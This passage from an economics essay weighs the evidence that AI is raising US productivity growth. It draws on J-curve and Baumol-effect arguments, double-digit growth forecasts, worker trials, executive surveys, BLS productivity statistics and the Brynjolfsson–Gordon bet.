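Brynjolfsson and colleagues use stock market valuations to estimate the unrecorded assets. Investors have valued firms at about $10 more for each dollar of computer equipment the firms own, which suggests that firms also make substantial investments in training and reorganisation when they buy computers, and that these never appear in the accounts. Adjusting for such assets raises the estimated level of American TFP by 11.3% at the end of 2004 and by 15.9% at the end of 2017. Most of the adjustment comes from software. Research spending has almost no net effect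 on measured growth because firms have invested in it steadily for decades.

The $10 figure is the weak point, because well-run firms may buy more computers, and investors may be paying for market power or for hopes that later disappoint. Even if the adjustment is right, a gap that widens from 11.3% to 15.9% over thirteen years adds only about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth. The adjustment also doesn't explain why growth slowed after 2004. In an early version of the calculation, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that it made the slowdown slightly worse, because official figures had understated growth by even more before 2004.

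AI firms are making investments that the statistics leave out. According to the IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026), companies often book the cost of training models, refining data and building applications as a running expense instead of an investment. Official data can therefore understate AI's wider effects, according to the same article, even while the data-centre boom makes its immediate contribution look too large.

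Critics object that the J-curve can be used to explain away any weak productivity figure by assuming that firms are still investing. Brynjolfsson, Benzell and colleagues come close to conceding this in a 2020 paper, where they say that optimism about early-stage technologies is "difficult to falsify" until decades have passed. The theory is useful as a forecast only if it specifies when the gains should arrive. In earlier research on computers, the benefits to firms peaked about seven years after the investment. If AI follows the same timetable, firms that adopted it in 2025 should see their largest gains around 2032. Brynjolfsson has also made a bet with Gordon about growth in the 2020s, which can be settled after the decade ends.

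The J-curve can also hide only a limited amount of growth. A constant amount of unrecorded investment lowers measured output but leaves its growth rate roughly unchanged. To hide a full point of growth every year for ten years, unrecorded investment would have to rise by about 1% of GDP each year, reaching 10% of GDP by the end of the decade. That is about as much as advanced economies now spend on producing software, research, design and other business knowledge combined. A J-curve could easily explain a few years of weak productivity figures, but it is unlikely to explain a decade of them.

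### The Baumol effect

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones apply the Baumol effect to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). The activities that AI has not improved take up a growing share of spending and eventually determine how fast the whole economy can grow.

Imagine that half of all spending goes to things AI can improve and half to things it can't, such as nursing, and that people want the two in fixed proportions. If AI makes its half of the economy $x$ times as productive, and workers move to wherever they are needed, total output rises by a factor of

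$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/x}.$$

Doubling productivity in the AI half raises total output by 33%. A tenfold increase raises it by 82%, at which point the AI half accounts for only 9% of spending. Even if AI made its half free, total output would only double, because all the workers would be nursing. This limit could disappear if people were willing to replace one kind of activity with the other. How readily they would do so is an open question, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that nobody knows how demand will respond for the products AI is most likely to affect.

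The Baumol effect is a much better argument against explosive growth than against one extra percentage point a year. Doubling output, the ceiling in the example, would add about 7 points a year if it took ten years. AI would only have to make its half of the economy 22% more productive to raise total output by 10%, roughly what one extra point a year adds over a decade. Growth could also continue past the ceiling if AI kept taking over activities from the slow half.

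Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, expects human institutions to limit how much AI raises growth. However capable AI becomes, regulators still have to approve drugs, and hospitals, universities and government offices still have to change how they work. In a January 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Cowen guessed that AI would add about half a percentage point a year to economic growth. That would fall short of the threshold, although after forty years the economy would be about a fifth larger than otherwise. Cowen's main evidence is historical. *The forthcoming rate of economic growth?* (2022), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes, responded to a prediction that AI would push American growth above 20% within ten years. It pointed out that electricity and mass consumption created an entirely different world in the fifty years after 1870 without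 extreme growth figures.

### Predictions of 10% growth or more

Some people in the AI industry expect something without precedent in a rich country. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, collect several examples. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said AI could push growth to 10–15% a year. The essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner has written of 30% or more, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to plan for years in the 2030s in which the economy doubles. Outside the AI companies, the investment manager ARK Invest considers 7% plausible, according to Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*

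Growth theory offers a serious case that AI could raise growth by far more than one percentage point. In ordinary growth models, adding machines without adding workers brings diminishing returns. If machines could do all the work, output would instead be proportional to capital, $Y = AK$, and would grow at $sA - \delta$, where $s$ is the share of output invested and $\delta$ is the share of capital that wears out each year. With 20% invested and 10% wearing out, growth reaches 10% if each dollar of capital produces a dollar of output a year ($A = 1$). That is two or three times what American capital produces now, but it isn't absurd for machines that replace skilled workers. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), then researchers at the forecasting group Epoch AI, argue that AI able to replace human labour broadly could make growth about ten times as fast. They consider nine objections, including regulation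 and production bottlenecks, and conclude that none decisively rules this out.

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept that standard theory allows this. They are very optimistic about the technology, and they cite OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, as a sign that an explosion in capabilities has already begun. But they doubt that growth above 10% will follow within ten to fifteen years, because several things would all have to happen. AI would have to automate work quickly across the whole economy, and people would have to keep spending heavily on what it automates, which the Baumol effect makes unlikely. Firms would have to invest and find buyers for the extra output, AI-driven cyberattacks would have to cause little damage, and automated research would have to make technology advance explosively.

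Moll and Imas recommend considering how rich a country will be before its growth rate. An economy that doubles in fifteen years has grown by 4.7% a year. At 16.6% a year, it would become ten times as large in the same time and a hundred times as large in thirty years. Moll and Imas suspect that AI researchers expect such rates partly because they extrapolate from the changes they see at work.

Their own baseline is growth of 4–5% a year, compared with about 2% now. They stress that this is not a forecast and that the uncertainty is enormous. They have also bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033, but that is a much safer claim, since they would win even if growth reached 12%.

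Economists who think the AI companies are far too optimistic can therefore still expect annual GDP growth two to three percentage points faster than today's. Because the American labour force is growing slowly, most of that increase would have to come from output per hour. Growth would also take time to reach the new rate. If it climbed steadily from 2% to 5% over fifteen years, it would average 3% over the first ten, one point above the current rate.

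## Evidence from workplaces and national statistics

If AI is going to add one percentage point to annual productivity growth within a decade, some of the gain should already be measurable. The clearest evidence comes from experiments on individual workers, because researchers can compare people who have AI with similar people who don't.

### Experiments on individual workers

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company in *Generative AI at Work* (2025). The company gradually introduced a tool that suggested replies during chats, so the researchers could compare agents who already had it with those who didn't yet. Access to the tool raised the number of problems an agent resolved per hour by 15% on average. Novices gained the most, as much as 34% according to Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025). The most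 skilled agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.

In a randomized experiment published in *Science* in 2023, Noy and Zhang paid 453 professionals, such as marketers and consultants, to write short documents like press releases and delicate emails. They gave half of them ChatGPT for the second task. The ChatGPT group finished 40% faster, and evaluators from the same occupations rated their work 18% better. The tasks were self-contained and needed no knowledge of a particular company.

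The largest randomised evidence comes from Cui and colleagues' *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (2026), which combines trials on 4,867 developers at three companies. Developers with an AI coding assistant completed 26% more tasks, though the confidence interval is wide, from about 6% to 46%. The trials ran mainly in 2022 and 2023, when assistants did little more than suggest the next few lines of code.

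METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, got the opposite result in 2025. It recruited 16 programmers who had worked for years on large open-source projects, and randomly decided for each of 246 tasks whether they could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

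That slowdown has probably gone. METR started a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers from the original study finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, but neither result rules out a small slowdown. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, which probably removed the tasks where it helped most. METR concluded that the true gain was probably larger than it had measured, and decided to redesign the experiment.

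### Why the gains shrink

A 40% gain on a task can become a very small gain for the economy. An analyst who spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week writing would save four hours if AI cut that time by 40%. If the analyst used AI for only half of the writing, it would save two hours. Half an hour of that might go to checking the results, and another half hour to polishing documents that were already good enough. That would leave one hour for extra work, or 2.5% of the week. If a quarter of the workforce were in the same position, the economy would see a one-time rise in output per hour of about 0.6%.

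One person's extra output may also have to wait for someone else's work. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) point out in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that a 10% improvement on a task need not make a firm 10% more productive if the bottleneck is elsewhere. A programmer who writes code twice as fast doesn't speed up a product launch that depends on a security review. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Rinehart (2026) said that quality can stagnate or fall when people rely on AI too much or use it for tasks beyond its abilities.

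Some of these losses should shrink as firms reorganise and models need less checking. The share of work that involves AI can also grow quickly. In *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, Bick, Blandin and Deming asked a representative sample of Americans how much they used generative AI and how much time it saved them. By August 2025 the time saved equalled 1.6% of all working hours, including the hours of people who never used it. They calculate that this could have raised labour productivity by up to 1.3% since ChatGPT's release, or just under half a percentage point a year.

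That is best read as an upper limit. METR's programmers misjudged even whether AI sped up or slowed down their own work, so workers' reports of time saved may be far off. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* adds that some of the data rest on the assumption that people put all the time they save to productive use. An employee who spends the saved time on a walk benefits from AI, but the employer's output per hour doesn't rise.

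### What firms report

Executives report much less change than workers do. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They responded between November 2025 and January 2026, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. About 70% of the firms used AI, yet over 80% reported that it had affected neither employment nor productivity in the previous three years. A revised version of the paper puts that share at nine in ten. The executives themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

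This finding fits poorly with what companies tell investors. Fortune cites a *Financial Times* analysis that found 374 of the S&P 500 companies discussed AI on earnings calls, mostly in positive terms. The finding fits better with the workers' survey, because an executive would struggle to notice a 1% gain spread over three years, especially if some of it came as easier working days.

The same executives expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% over the next three years. Even this optimistic forecast amounts to slightly less than half a percentage point a year, about half the threshold. It leaves out any gain from more productive firms taking business from less productive ones. It also predates most of the advances in AI during 2026, so executives might well give a higher number today.

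Adoption figures vary widely because surveys count different things. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) reports that nearly 40% of American adults under 65 had used AI tools by late 2024. The Census Bureau instead asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. In the latest figures, about a quarter had, up from 18% a year earlier, and the share was above 60% among computing and publishing firms, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026).

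A firm counts as an AI user however little it uses AI, and Soto and colleagues conclude that use is still shallow even where many firms report it. They draw on Yotzov's survey and on a survey of nearly 750 corporate executives by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. Use could therefore grow a lot, but there is little reason to expect a large effect in the national figures so far.

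### American productivity figures

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). Headlines used 3.6%, which is how much productivity would rise in a year if it kept growing at its third-quarter pace. Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that output grew at an annual rate of 3.7% that quarter and hours worked at 0.1%.

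Productivity growth in a single quarter is close to useless for judging AI's effect because revisions can be large. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first put second-quarter growth at 1.4% and later raised it to 2.1%. It cut the first-quarter figure from 0.8% to 0.3%, Quartz (2026) reported. The 3.6% figure is also a first estimate, and the Bureau publishes a second about 30 days later and a third about two months after that. According to the Bureau, the third estimate has usually fallen between 1.1 points below the first and 1.4 points above it, so an ordinary revision can be larger than the one-point increase in question.

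Longer averages are more reliable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) gives these for private businesses outside farming:

| Growth, % a year | Labour productivity | TFP |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2007 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 2019–2025 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 2024 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 2025 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

Labour productivity has grown 0.7 percentage points a year faster since 2019 than in the previous business cycle. If AI had already added more than one point a year over this period, growth without it would have been below 1.2%, slower than in the years after the financial crisis. Comparing the years since 2022 with 2013–2019, as CSIS does, gives a larger increase of 1.1 points.

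Growth also slowed in 2025, as businesses were adopting AI more quickly, and TFP accounted for most of the slowdown. A November release, summarised by Targeted News Service, showed that TFP rose in only 7 of 19 major industries in 2025, led by wholesale trade. A year earlier it had risen in 13 of 21, led by retail and agriculture, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity* page. None of these leading industries is among the heaviest users of AI. One year is too short to establish a trend, but these figures are not what one would expect if an AI productivity boom had already begun.

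### Data centres in the GDP figures

Building a data centre adds to GDP, but it also takes hours of work. If the builders produce as much per hour as the average American worker, overall output per hour stays the same.

Much of the equipment also comes from abroad. When a company imports $100 million of servers, investment rises by $100 million, but statisticians subtract the same amount for imports, so GDP doesn't change. Soto and colleagues add up spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtract the imports. From the start of 2025 to early 2026, the total contributed meaningfully to GDP growth. However, the contribution varied greatly between quarters, and in some quarters imports offset most of the investment. The total also includes ordinary office computers and software unrelated to AI.

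Once the servers are installed, the Bureau counts them as capital and assumes they contribute to output in proportion to what they cost. An idle data centre would therefore appear in the accounts as a gain from capital and an equal loss of TFP. Idle capacity could in principle explain some of the weak TFP growth in 2025, but the construction boom had not yet sped up capital deepening across the economy. Capital per hour contributed 0.9 percentage points to labour productivity growth that year, down from 1.1 in 2024. The 2025 figure is preliminary and less detailed than those for earlier years.

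### The dispute over the cause

In February 2026, Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* that the gains from AI had begun to arrive. New data had lowered the estimated number of jobs created in 2025 while GDP stayed strong, and he calculated that productivity had risen by about 2.7% that year. The geekway blog post *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* quotes his conclusion that the United States was moving from an investment phase "into a harvest phase", the upward part of the J-curve. Alex Imas also changed his mind, writing in March that he now saw signs of AI in the national data. He wrote this in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a review he keeps updating.

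The evidence has since weakened. The Bureau's figure for 2025 was 2.2% instead of 2.7%, and the first quarter of 2026 was poor. The revision to the job count may also be misleading. The Productivity Institute's *U.S. Productivity Growth Revival Appears* (2026) explains that statisticians correct the count using unemployment insurance records, which leave out unauthorised immigrants. If those people are still working, the correction removes their hours but leaves their output in GDP, which makes productivity look higher than it is.

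Timing is a harder problem for Brynjolfsson's argument. Syverson (2026), who developed the J-curve with Brynjolfsson, dates the start of the faster growth to mid-2022, several months before ChatGPT's release and well before AI investment was large enough to matter. Americans were changing jobs and starting businesses unusually often then, which could have raised productivity by moving people into better-run firms. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve also conclude that the pickup probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. But they expect AI's effects to be large and persistent, and Syverson thinks AI becomes a more plausible cause the longer the fast growth lasts.

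If AI were already a major cause of faster productivity growth, growth should have risen most in the industries that use AI most. Syverson compared each sector's contribution to productivity growth in 2019–2025 with its contribution in 2007–2019. Contributions did rise more in sectors that use more AI, but the correlation was weak enough to be due to chance. Retail is the main exception, since it uses little AI and accelerated sharply. Leaving it out more than doubles the correlation, though Syverson warns that dropping an inconvenient sector puts the result on "thin statistical ice". Soto and colleagues find that productivity grows faster in industries highly exposed to AI, such as finance and information, but this pattern has been fairly steady over time, so AI is unlikely to be the cause.

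Economists at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which produces the GDP figures, are somewhat more positive. In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) find in their main model that AI raises productivity, although an alternative model qualifies the result. The national accounts have no separate entry for AI, so the economists inferred its effect from industry data.

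Some of the disagreement is about what counts as AI. Daniel Rock, the third economist behind the J-curve, told geekway that the AI now showing up in the statistics is the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is still too new to show up. This is compatible with the Federal Reserve paper, which is mainly about generative AI, and would fit the finding by Bontadini and colleagues that software was lifting productivity before ChatGPT. But it is hard to test, because older machine learning is built into so much ordinary software. Brynjolfsson, Rock and the geekway blogger co-founded Workhelix, which helps businesses adopt AI, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

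Jason Furman credits AI with only about half a percentage point of productivity growth in total since 2019, or less than a tenth of a point a year. That is as low as Acemoglu's forecast for the coming decade. Yet Furman forecasts that annual productivity growth will rise by about a full point. His forecast therefore depends little on current data, because almost all of the AI contribution he expects must still be to come.

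### The Brynjolfsson–Gordon bet

Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon have a $400 bet on productivity growth in the 2020s. Brynjolfsson wins if growth in private American businesses outside farming averages more than 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. That threshold looked ambitious when they made the bet, since Gordon put the average for the 2010s at 1.1%.

Brynjolfsson is now well ahead in his bet with Gordon. Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, according to Times of Oman. With a little over three years left, he would win if it grew by about 1% a year, which is slower than in the decade that made Gordon pessimistic. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 14 people answering *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year* gave Brynjolfsson a 66% chance. That seems low, although a deep recession or a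 large revision to hours worked could change the outcome.

But the bet is a poor test of AI's effect because it counts productivity growth from any source. Almost three of its ten years had passed before ChatGPT was released, and the faster growth since then could have come partly from new businesses or miscounted immigrants. The threshold is also only 0.3 points above the 2007–2019 average of 1.5%, so Brynjolfsson could win even if AI had added far less than one point a year.
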